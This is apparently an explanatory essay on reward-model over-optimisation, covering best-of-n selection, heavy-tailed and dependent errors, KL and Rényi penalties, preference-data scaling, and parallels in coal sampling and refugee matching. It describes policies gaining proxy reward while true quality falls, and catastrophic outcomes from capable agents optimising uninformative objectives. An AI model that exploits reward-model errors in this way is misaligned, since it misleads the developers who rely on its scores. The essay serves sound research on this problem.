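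## Whether independent errors can make true reward fall

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, the gold reward rose and then fell as selection continued. Errors that are independent of true quality can cause this pattern even when the reward model scores no unfamiliar responses, but not if the errors are normally distributed.

### A rare bonus

Suppose that the true quality of a policy's responses follows a standard normal distribution, and that a reward model scores 99% of them exactly right and overrates the rest by 10 points, regardless of quality.

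If none of the responses in a best-of-n choice has the bonus, the one with the highest true quality is chosen, and its quality averages m_n. If exactly one has the bonus, it is almost always chosen, and its quality averages zero because the bonus is assigned at random. If k responses have the bonus, the best of those k is chosen, and its quality averages m_k.

The chance that none of ten responses has the bonus is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. That case contributes 0.904 × 1.539 = 1.392 to the winner's average true quality. Two responses have the bonus 0.4% of the time, which adds 0.002, for a total of 1.39.

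With 100 responses, the chance of no bonus is only 0.366. The contributions are:

- no bonus: 0.366 × 2.508 = 0.918
- one bonus: 0.370 × 0 = 0
- two bonuses: 0.185 × 0.564 = 0.104
- three bonuses: 0.061 × 0.846 = 0.052
- four or more: 0.019

The total is 1.09, well below the figure for ten responses.

| Responses (n) | Chance of at least one bonus | Average winning score | Its average true quality |
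|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.35 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 18% | 3.36 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 63% | 7.43 | 1.09 |
| 230 | 90% | 9.83 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 11.50 | 1.50 |

The score rises steadily as the number of responses grows, but true quality peaks at about 24 responses and reaches its lowest point near 230. Quality then recovers because a sample of 1,000 contains about ten responses with the bonus, and the best of those ten has the highest score.

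The reward model errs at the same rate on every response, however many there are. A fall in true reward therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has reached responses outside the range where the reward model works.

True reward falls because a higher score no longer implies a better response. A response that scores 2.5 is nearly always worth 2.5, but one that scores 9 is nearly always worth −1. A developer who knew about the bonus could subtract 10 from every score above 5, and the response selected from 100 would then have an average quality of 2.51. Unlike shrinkage in the simple model, this correction changes which response wins, even though all the responses share the same noise and prior.

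The example matches the OpenAI curve poorly in one respect, because its true quality recovers. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted has no recovery, and it continued to predict the gold reward accurately up to 60,000 responses.

### Which errors allow a fall

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that true reward under best-of-n never falls as n grows if the independent error has a log-concave probability density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards. The normal distribution qualifies, as does the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. For any other smooth density, there is a case with just two levels of quality where expected quality dips as the score rises. Such a dip doesn't always make true reward fall as n grows, because best-of-n averages over a range of scores and can smooth it out. The errors in the bonus example, which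 are either 0 or 10, are far from log-concave.

Heavy-tailed errors are the other important exception. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. A response with an extremely high score could be a good response with a large error, or a response one point worse with an error one point larger. If the errors are standard normal, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so the better response is a much more plausible explanation. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed model, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times less likely than an error of 9, and an error of 100 is only 4% less likely than one of 99, so a score that extreme is almost no evidence of quality.

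Gui and colleagues show that if true quality has an upper limit and errors are normal, the true quality of best-of-n selections approaches that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, true quality levels off somewhere between the starting average and the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, true quality returns to the starting average, so any earlier gain disappears.

True quality can peak at a small n. When half the responses are correct and the errors follow t-distributions with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, the peaks are at n = 5, 11 and about 23, respectively. (Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails.) Tripling the size of the errors hardly moved these peaks. With lighter tails, the fall can come too late to observe. In simulations with up to 512 responses, true quality turned down in every case with six or fewer degrees of freedom but was still rising with 30, although the theory predicts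 that it eventually falls.

True quality eventually returns to the starting average even if only a small fraction of responses have heavy-tailed errors and the rest have normal ones. If the fraction is one in a million, best-of-n appears to work well until n approaches a million, so no test on a limited number of responses can rule out a later decline.

### A floor under true quality

Independent errors can erase the whole gain from selection, but the selected response is still at least as good, on average, as a random pick. Let V be a response's true quality, ε its error and S = V + ε its score. Assume that all n candidates come from the same distribution and that ε is independent of V. Let w(s) be the chance that the selection rule picks a given candidate if its score is s. For best-of-n, this is the chance that the other n − 1 scores are all lower. If the rule favours higher scores, w(s)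 never decreases as s rises.

The rule picks one of n candidates that are alike in advance, so E[w(S)] = 1/n, and the winner's true quality averages n·E[V·w(S)].

Now fix the error at some value e, and take two independent draws of quality, V and V′. With the same error, the better response has the higher score and at least as high a chance of winning, so:

(V − V′)·(w(V + e) − w(V′ + e)) ≥ 0

Averaging over both draws and expanding the product gives:

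E[V·w(V + e)] ≥ E[V]·E[w(V + e)]

This is Chebyshev's association inequality. Because V has the same distribution whatever the error, we can average over all values of e:

E[V·w(S)] ≥ E[V]·E[w(S)] = E[V]/n

Multiplying by n shows that the winner's true quality averages at least E[V], which is what a random pick would give.

The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It also applies to a rule that keeps every response scoring above a threshold, and to training that multiplies each response's probability by an increasing function of its score. It doesn't apply to the coal-blending program that minimises cost under an ash limit, because that program doesn't simply favour low readings.

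In the discussion of the forum post *when is goodhart catastrophic*, a question about utility falling to minus infinity got the reply that "it isn't true under the assumptions we are making", which include independence.

A fall below the starting point therefore shows that the errors depend on the response. Such falls happen with real reward models. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on a public set of 32 responses per prompt. On programming tasks, three of the models did best at n = 1, which is a random pick. At n = 32, the share of correct programs was 17 percentage points lower than at n = 1 for two of them and 8 points lower for the third.

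One simple kind of dependence is unequal spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls to zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly:

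n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. Lowering the standard deviation of wrong answers to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide, especially for small n, but it shows that a small difference in spread can change n* greatly.

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in the scores that six reward models gave to mathematics and programming answers. They used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Yudkowsky's example of five bad options with very noisy estimates works the same way.

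### Searching beyond the starting policy

The floor is the average of the pool being searched, and a powerful optimiser may search a worse pool than the one it started from. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a theory on this difference by comparing two baselines. The first is the best policy a designer could choose with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but does little harm. The second baseline is the result of competently maximising a reward function that contains no information about what people want. The paper defines a catastrophe as performance below a threshold between the two.

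In their simplest model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose uninformed actions lead to safe outcomes 99% of the time, but only 0.1% of the outcomes a capable agent could bring about are safe. An agent that maximises pure noise over those outcomes reaches a safe one 0.1% of the time. The noise is independent of true value, as in the proof above, but the average outcome the agent searches over is far worse than the average outcome of uninformed actions. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it chooses only among responses sampled from the starting policy.

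Marklund and colleagues then derive a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe. The bound is the product of 1/p and a factor that grows with the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The 1/p factor arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and has to describe enough safe ones to cover every situation.

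If the safety threshold in the example is 50% and p is one in a million, the bound is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The authors expect far larger numbers in practice, because describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, but this estimate is informal. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas developers train reward models to generalise. An extension lets values be identical within groups of similar outcomes, and the authors argue that the requirement can remain just as large.

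They also prove that, however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy that does better than the uninformed policy when optimised by some limited amount. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It resembles the rise and fall of the gold reward, but the theorem only establishes that such a proxy exists and doesn't describe what a typical one would do.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

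Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a penalty of β times the KL divergence can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

The construction slightly raises the probability of very high rewards. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t³ for t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 points of average reward. Its KL divergence is about 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹), less a small correction, or 0.15. If the policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. With a normal error of the same standard deviation,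 gaining 15 points requires a KL divergence of about 150.

A larger β doesn't help, because the policy can always move to rarer and more extreme errors. The true quality of its responses hardly changes because, as Kwa and colleagues prove, the average of a light-tailed quantity can move only slightly when the KL divergence is small. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward is huge but true quality is no better than at the start.

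For light-tailed errors, by contrast, they prove that true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the error is independent of true quality and true quality has no upper limit. The result covers only the end point. In the bonus example, the errors are bounded, so true quality also grows without limit as n increases, but it falls by almost half along the way.

The heavy-tailed theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case true quality might still improve. They are more worried about developers who hold KL divergence fixed. A policy that already earns most of its reward from extreme errors can then raise that reward more easily by sacrificing quality than by making the errors less often.

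Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large changes in the probability of rare events more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so moving to rarer errors increases the penalty. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, limiting it also kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

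### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. So did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

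They also searched for strings with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, so they found no sign of the catastrophic case.

This leaves the downturn in OpenAI's experiment unexplained, since light-tailed, independent errors should allow true quality to grow. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. Rare errors of a fixed size are another possibility. A sample of 16,000 would probably miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 responses, but when one response is chosen from 60,000, such an error would affect the choice nearly half the time.

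The distribution of scores is also an imperfect guide to the distribution of errors. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how densely each prompt's responses cluster near the highest possible score to decide how far to trust the top scores, without needing correct answers. Gui and colleagues tested a different measure based on scores alone, the spread of the top scores, and found it worse than guessing at identifying where a limit on n would help. Checking whether the highest-scoring responses were correct identified these cases almost perfectly, but so did measuring the ordinary accuracy of the reward model's rankings.

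By that check, failures were uncommon. Across 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in six, all in programming. Only one reward model showed a clear rise and then a fall, peaking at two responses. In another test, four reward models chose among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, and none showed a clear downturn when it scored the question and answer together. Yu and colleagues did find a decline on school mathematics, using a different reward model and up to 512 responses, so the result depends on the models and the number of responses.

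### Light tails in coal sampling

Errors in ash readings are light-tailed because ash content lies between 0% and 100% and each reading averages many increments. For a pile with 14% ash, consider a reading based on 34 increments, the number that ISO's default precision requires for unwashed coal. One increment with no ash would lower the reading by only 0.4 percentage points, while one of pure rock would raise it by 2.5 points. A low reading makes a pile more likely to be chosen, so selection favours downward errors, which have the tighter limit.

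These limits do not apply to blunders such as mislabelled samples. Suppose piles average 12% ash with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the laboratory measures every sample perfectly, but one sample in a hundred is mislabelled and comes from a coal with 4% ash. A buyer who picks the pile with the lowest reading gets 10.6% ash on average when choosing among ten piles and 11.1% among 100. Among 1,000 piles, the chosen one almost always has a mislabelled sample, so it averages 12% ash, the same as a pile picked at random. A reading of 4% would stand out in such a region, though, and a second sample would reveal the mistake.

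## The 2026 experiment on preference data

A coal buyer who distrusts a reading can pay for another sample, and the developer of a reward model can similarly pay for more preference comparisons, though it is harder to know how much they will help. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the benefit in their 2022 experiment. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula in which the highest gold reward a developer can reach grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that optimising a reward model resembles choosing among noisy options.

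### A ceiling on the gain

The formula comes from a simplified model with a very large set of possible responses. Their gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, regardless of its quality. A dataset records which response is better in each of M pairs. Whoever picks the pairs doesn't know the rewards or the prompts that users will later send.

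The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing their quality, so its gold reward averages μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed K on average. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain in gold reward obeys the following limit, whatever the training method:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, because the policy can't move far enough to use the information in the data when K is small, and moving further gains nothing when M is small.

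The probability p represents how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another. If p is 1, every response in the dataset is a candidate answer to every prompt. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, so the table uses 0.01 for illustration. The table's last column gives the value of n at which best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of log(1 + 2pM).

| Comparisons (M) | Compared responses that suit a prompt (2pM) | Highest possible gain | Responses worth drawing (n) |
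|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2.3σ | 34 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 3.3σ | 550 |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 4.2σ | 16,000 |

The number of responses worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the data, while the gain grows very slowly.

### Both halves of the proof

The limit from K starts with a policy that ignores the comparisons. Its choice has nothing to do with quality, so the gold reward of the chosen response is normally distributed. A small KL divergence leaves little room to shift probability towards the upper tail of that distribution. A standard inequality from information theory makes this precise, because for any positive number t:

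gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t is √(2K)/σ, and it then equals σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons, M, limits how much reward a policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives only the average reward. Even with the exact gold reward of every compared response, a policy could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected reward exceeds the average by at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). Label noise cannot improve the policy's information, so the same limit applies to noisy comparisons.

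The ceiling is informative only if some dataset can bring a policy near it, so Aouad and colleagues describe one that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. As M grows, the policy's gain comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. At realistic sizes, the gain can be much further from the ceiling. With p at 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the dataset ranks 774 responses, about eight of them suit a given prompt, and the gain is about 1.4σ against a ceiling of 4.2σ.

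With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. The loss from ranking errors shrinks to zero as M grows, but the proof guarantees only a very slow rate. If the label noise is on the same scale as σ, the proven upper bound on the loss falls below one standard deviation only after about 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The actual loss is probably far smaller than this bound, and a weaker guarantee covers datasets of ordinary size.

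### Ten proxies and a million responses

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with newer models. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, about a third of them on coding. Aouad and colleagues divided each set of 600 into 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of them.

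They then took 128 new prompts and generated 8,192 responses to each, just over a million in all. For each proxy, they measured the average gold reward of the best-of-n choice at many values of n and recorded the highest. The largest n was 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0. They also tried exponential tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy reward. Tilting approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it doesn't train a policy and covers only the sampled responses.

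Picking n by the measured gold reward means choosing among noisy estimates, so the recorded peaks are slightly too high on average. The bias should be small because neighbouring values of n give very similar results. A more important limitation is that developers have no gold reward to find the peak with. The experiment measures what a proxy could deliver if selection stopped at the right n.

### How well √log M fits

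In each setting, Aouad and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a + b√log M to the peaks of ten proxies. The table gives R², the share of the variation between the ten peaks that the curve accounts for.

| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
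| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The range of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract applies only to the exact labels. Of the noisy labels, 33.6% favoured the response with the lower gold reward. Human annotators may be about as inconsistent, judging by the experiments of Dubois and colleagues.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, those curves have R² values of 0.571 and 0.803. √log M and log M are much harder to tell apart, with R² values of 0.992 and 0.990 in the same setting. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M, but the difference is well within what chance could produce.

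This is unsurprising, because the two curves have almost the same shape over the range tested. At the ten dataset sizes used for the smallest proxy, a linear function of √log M fits log M with an R² of 0.998. For the larger proxies, the 1.7-billion and 4-billion models, however, statistical tests favoured √log M with exact labels under both methods of selection. With noisy labels and tilting, the difference was not significant for the 1.7-billion model.

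The choice of curve affects forecasts. If a developer collected a thousand times more data than the largest dataset here, the further improvement would be 0.85 times as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons under √log M, and 1.11 times as large under log M. Returns diminish slowly under both curves. Under √log M, doubling the data from 600 to 1,200 comparisons brings 13% of the total improvement over the experiment's range, and doubling it from 150,000 to 300,000 brings 10%.

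Aouad and colleagues compared only four curves, so another slow-growing function might fit just as well. The intercept a and slope b are also free parameters, so the experiment tests the shape of the growth but not the size of the gain the theorem allows.

The gold rewards weren't exactly normal either. Aouad and colleagues examined four prompts closely and found that the distributions were skewed towards low scores, most strongly for a creative-writing prompt, and departed from normal in the tails. The skew suggests that excellent responses were rarer than they would be under a normal distribution. The √log M curve still fitted well, so it may not depend much on normality.

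### Why the proof doesn't explain the fit

The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the reasoning behind it. Each training response appeared in only one pair. If rewards were independent, as in the model, each comparison would show only that one response was better than another chosen at random. The winners would average 0.56σ above the mean, and the data would give no reason to prefer one winner to another. The gain could then never exceed 0.56σ, however many pairs the dataset contained.

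A further difficulty is that none of the test prompts appeared in training, and hardly any of the million test responses can have either. Taken literally, the theory therefore puts p near zero and predicts almost no gain. Real proxies do better because a neural network learns what good responses have in common and applies it to new ones. The theory represents this generalisation only through the value of p and doesn't explain it.

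More data might instead make every score more reliable. In the stockpile model, the chosen option's true lead averages √λ·τ·m_N, where τ is the standard deviation of true values. If extra comparisons raised the reliability λ, gold reward would rise even if the data covered no additional candidates. The published fits can't distinguish this from the theorem's explanation.

It is also unclear what M measures. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, and updated the proxy once for every 600 comparisons. The smallest dataset therefore had two prompts and one update, while the largest had 1,000 prompts and 500 updates. The number of updates is probably not the whole explanation, since extra passes over the same data did not improve Gao and colleagues' proxies. But a developer can't tell from this experiment whether 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would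 be as useful as 300,000 spread over 1,000 prompts.

In practice, comparisons also differ in value. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes training the same reward model on almost every popular public preference dataset, singly and all together. None of these versions outperformed one trained on a carefully selected mixture, and the paper concludes that accumulating pairs isn't enough. The test used standard benchmarks rather than the gold reward after optimisation, but it suggests that the quality of comparisons matters as well as their number.

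The theorem assumes that nobody uses information about quality to choose the pairs, but developers often do. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), which studies the rewards that models learn from such data, cites evidence that pairing the best and worst of several responses can improve training. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work, along with human preferences and actual policy training.

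### A proxy with no downturn

In their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its posterior mean, which is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. As with a shrunken ash reading, the estimate for whichever response the policy picks is right on average, so there is no average shortfall.

Gold reward also can't fall as K grows. A larger K keeps every earlier policy available and adds new ones, so the best attainable proxy reward can't fall, and gold reward equals proxy reward on average. Aouad and colleagues warn that raising K faster than log(pM) risks over-optimisation, but in their model the extra movement brings no benefit but does no harm. A downturn in practice must come from the difference between this ideal proxy and the ones developers train.

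The ideal proxy and a trained network score unfamiliar responses differently. Suppose the comparisons have settled the quality of one response in a hundred, and a program selects the highest-scoring of 10,000. The ideal proxy gives the other 9,900 the average score, so the program picks the best of the 100 whose quality is known, which is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If a trained network instead gives the 9,900 scores with the same spread as real quality but no relation to it, the program picks one of them about 99% of the time, and the average gain is only 0.04 standard deviations.

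That gain would still rise slowly as the program drew more responses. But if the meaningless scores varied more than the real ones, responses with meaningless scores would increasingly displace the known ones, and the gain would peak and then fall towards zero. Aouad and colleagues cite a related 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, who proved that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward estimate can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

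Even an ideal proxy is limited by the information it receives. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so the largest dataset here, with 300,000 comparisons, provides at most 300,000 bits. In the earlier example based on the theory of Marklund and colleagues, a safe objective needed about 4 million bits, which would take more than 13 times as many comparisons.

### More analyses or more piles

Under the increment formula for coal sampling, doubling the number of separately analysed sub-lots halves the variance of a pile's reading, and ISO states that a sampling scheme can in principle reach any precision. A buyer can also check the error directly by taking duplicate samples. In an ISO example, ten pairs are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true precision lies between 0.70 and 1.75 times the estimate. No comparable formula gives the error in a reward model's score for a particular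 response.

Reducing error helps only up to a point if the list of piles is fixed. Suppose the piles' true ash content has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and each analysis uses 17 increments of unwashed coal, giving a standard error of 0.70 points. A buyer can use extra analyses to retest the same ten piles or, if more are on offer, to test new ones. The table shows how far below average the chosen pile's true ash content will be.

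| Total analyses | Spread over the same ten piles | One for each new pile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| 40 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.53 | 2.65 |

With ten piles, the improvement cannot exceed 1.54 points, the lead the best pile would have if every reading were perfect. The improvement keeps growing if new piles are added, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of analyses. The √log M formula has the same slow growth for the same reason, which is that each measurement brings in new candidates.

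The supply of options usually limits how selective coal users can be. The steel plant studied in *Machine Learning Surrogated Coal Blend Optimisation for Inventory-Aware Coking* (Nimbalkar, Kashyap and Nagaraju, 2026), for example, blended ten types of coal. But a language model can write an almost unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so the data determine how selective a developer can usefully be.

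A coal user can end up in the same position by searching over blends with a learned model. Nimbalkar and colleagues trained models on records of 61 batches to predict coke quality from the blend. They then ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising blends. With a population of 200 and up to 200 generations, it could examine around 40,000 blends using models trained on 61 batches.

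## Refugee matching and the errors of learned models

A program that searches 40,000 coal blends using a model fitted to 61 batches chooses among predictions, because nobody has made or tested most of those blends. Agencies that resettle refugees have begun to choose cities for them in the same way. A model predicts each newcomer's chance of a job in each city from the agencies' records of where past refugees went and who found work. A program then fills the available places to maximise the predicted number of jobs. Published estimates of the resulting rise in employment range from 22% to 75%.

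Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the optimizer's curse could produce gains of this size by itself. They simulated refugees and cities resembling the American data, but made each person's chance of a job the average of a personal score and a city score. If two refugees swap cities, the expected number of jobs doesn't change, so all assignments that fill every place do equally well on average.

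In each run, they trained a model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used it to assign 1,000 more to 43 cities. Boosted decision trees, the type of model used in the best-known refugee study, predicted that the new assignment would raise employment by about 60%. A penalised regression and a set of random forests predicted smaller false gains, though the order of the three changed under other settings. Retraining the models on resampled versions of the same data, a common check, left the regression's false gain in place and only reduced that of the trees.

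Judging a decision by a model's own predictions is common. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that fitted a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a predictive model, and 35 used the same model they had used to optimise the decision. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. The survey shows how many results are exposed to the curse, but not that any particular one is wrong.

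### A straight line fitted to a bent curve

A misspecified model cannot represent the true relationship, however much data it is fitted to. Suppose a treatment can have any strength t from 0 to 1. The outcome rises steadily from 0 at t = 0 to 100 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over all strengths and fits a straight line through the origin, y = βt.

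Bastani and colleagues show that least squares gives β = y_max·(1 + t₀)/2, where t₀ is the strength at which the outcome peaks and y_max is its value there. Here β is 99.5. The fitted line keeps rising, so the analyst chooses t = 1, expects an outcome of 99.5 and gets 0.

The model is good by the usual standards. It accounts for 96% of the variation in outcomes, because it is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range. Splitting the data would not expose the error, since a second analyst with a separate half would fit the same line and confirm the forecast of 99.5. Trying the treatment at full strength would expose it at once.

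### A penalty that divides the credit

A more flexible model may be able to represent the truth, but it will fit the noise unless analysts constrain it. They usually do this by regularisation, which penalises large coefficients.

In a second example from Bastani and colleagues, agencies have sent nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A. A personal trait x, which averages zero, improves the outcome by b per unit in both cities, so it makes no difference who goes where. The model includes an effect of x shared by both cities and an extra effect in B alone. Almost everyone in the data lives in B, so the data determine little more than the sum of the two effects, which is b.

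Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Two coefficients of b/2 have half the penalty of a single coefficient of b, so ridge regression gives each effect about b/2. The model then correctly predicts bx for B but predicts only bx/2 for A. For a refugee with x = −1, it predicts −b in B and −b/2 in A, so it recommends A, with a predicted improvement of b/2. If x follows a standard normal distribution, this false gain averages b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b per refugee.

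A new sample of refugees gives the same even division and the same false gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that if the share of refugees sent to A falls as the sample grows, the prediction error can shrink to zero while the false gain stays above roughly 0.13b. If that share stays fixed, the false gain eventually disappears.

Ridge regression is a form of shrinkage, which was a remedy for the curse in the coal examples. The difference here is the prior, which amounts to assuming that the two effects are equally likely to be large. If the trait mattered only in B, moving people with negative x to A would gain 0.4b, twice the forecast. The forecast of 0.2b is right on average over the possibilities the prior allows, but in the example the gain is zero. The agency cannot tell which case it is in by collecting more records from B.

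### Why the usual checks fail

Let R(x, t) be the model's prediction for person x in city t minus the true value. The forecast for a new assignment is too high by the average of R over the person-city pairs in that assignment. Tests of accuracy and calibration measure R only over the pairs in the historical data, where the average can be small even if it is large over the pairs that the program selects.

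Random assignment makes the refugees in different cities comparable, but it doesn't add outcomes for a city that received few people or for a rare combination of nationality and city.

Sample splitting removes only part of the error. For example, two models trained on separate data might each estimate the value of ten equally good options, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The first model overestimates its top-rated option by 1.54 on average. If the errors are pure noise, the second model's estimate of that option is right on average. If half the error variance is systematic, and so shared by both models, the second model still overestimates the option by 0.77 on average. If all of it is systematic, as in the example of the straight line, splitting removes none of the overestimate.

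Splitting does work when each estimate is unbiased. Berman and colleagues study randomised experiments with a few treatments, where the estimate for each treatment is the average outcome of the people who received it. This is why splitting worked well for them.

### The reply from the refugee researchers

Inverse probability weighting can evaluate a new assignment from historical outcomes without a predictive model. It counts only the refugees who happened to go to the city that the program would have chosen for them, and weights each by one divided by the probability of that placement. If the probabilities are correct, the result has little or no bias, but it is imprecise because it uses few refugees. With 43 equally large cities, only about 23 of 1,000 would count.

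Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, applied this method to the data, predictions and assignments from the original 2018 study, which several of them wrote. They also used augmented weighting, which corrects the model's predictions using the observed errors. The table gives the estimated rise in the employment rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals, for the original data and for later data with newer models.

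| Method | Original data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own forecast | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Augmented weighting, local version | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

Bansak and colleagues found no evidence of the winner's curse in the 2018 results. They suggest that regularisation may have pulled the predictions towards the average, so that the models understated how much the choice of city mattered. Regularisation can therefore bias a forecast in either direction.

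Across all their set-ups, the estimates that use observed outcomes are positive, and most differ significantly from zero, which is good evidence that matching helps. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the curse, because all three intervals for the original data in the table include a gain half as large as the model's forecast.

The two groups disagree less than this exchange might suggest. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers before publishing it, and they accept that the new estimates establish real gains. They also warn that their simulation shows that a model can forecast a large gain whether or not one exists, not that matching is ineffective.

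Using a learned model can also make decisions worse. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that matching some groups of refugees by predicted employment would have left fewer of them employed than the existing placement policy did.

### Errors that options share

If a crew misses a band of rock in one coal pile, the reading for the next pile is unaffected. In a fitted model, all the predictions depend on the same coefficients, so one wrong coefficient changes many of them together. An error that raised every prediction equally would not change the choice. But if the coefficient for one feature is too high, the predictions for all the options with that feature rise relative to the rest, and the program favours the whole group.

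A linear model shows how this changes the size of the curse. Suppose the model scores options on k features, measured as distances from the average of the training data. All the options are equally good, and each coefficient has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. A program that can choose any option at distance r from the average will pick the one where the errors add up to the largest overestimate. The estimate for that option will be too high by about rσ√k, or 3.1σ for ten features and a distance of 1.

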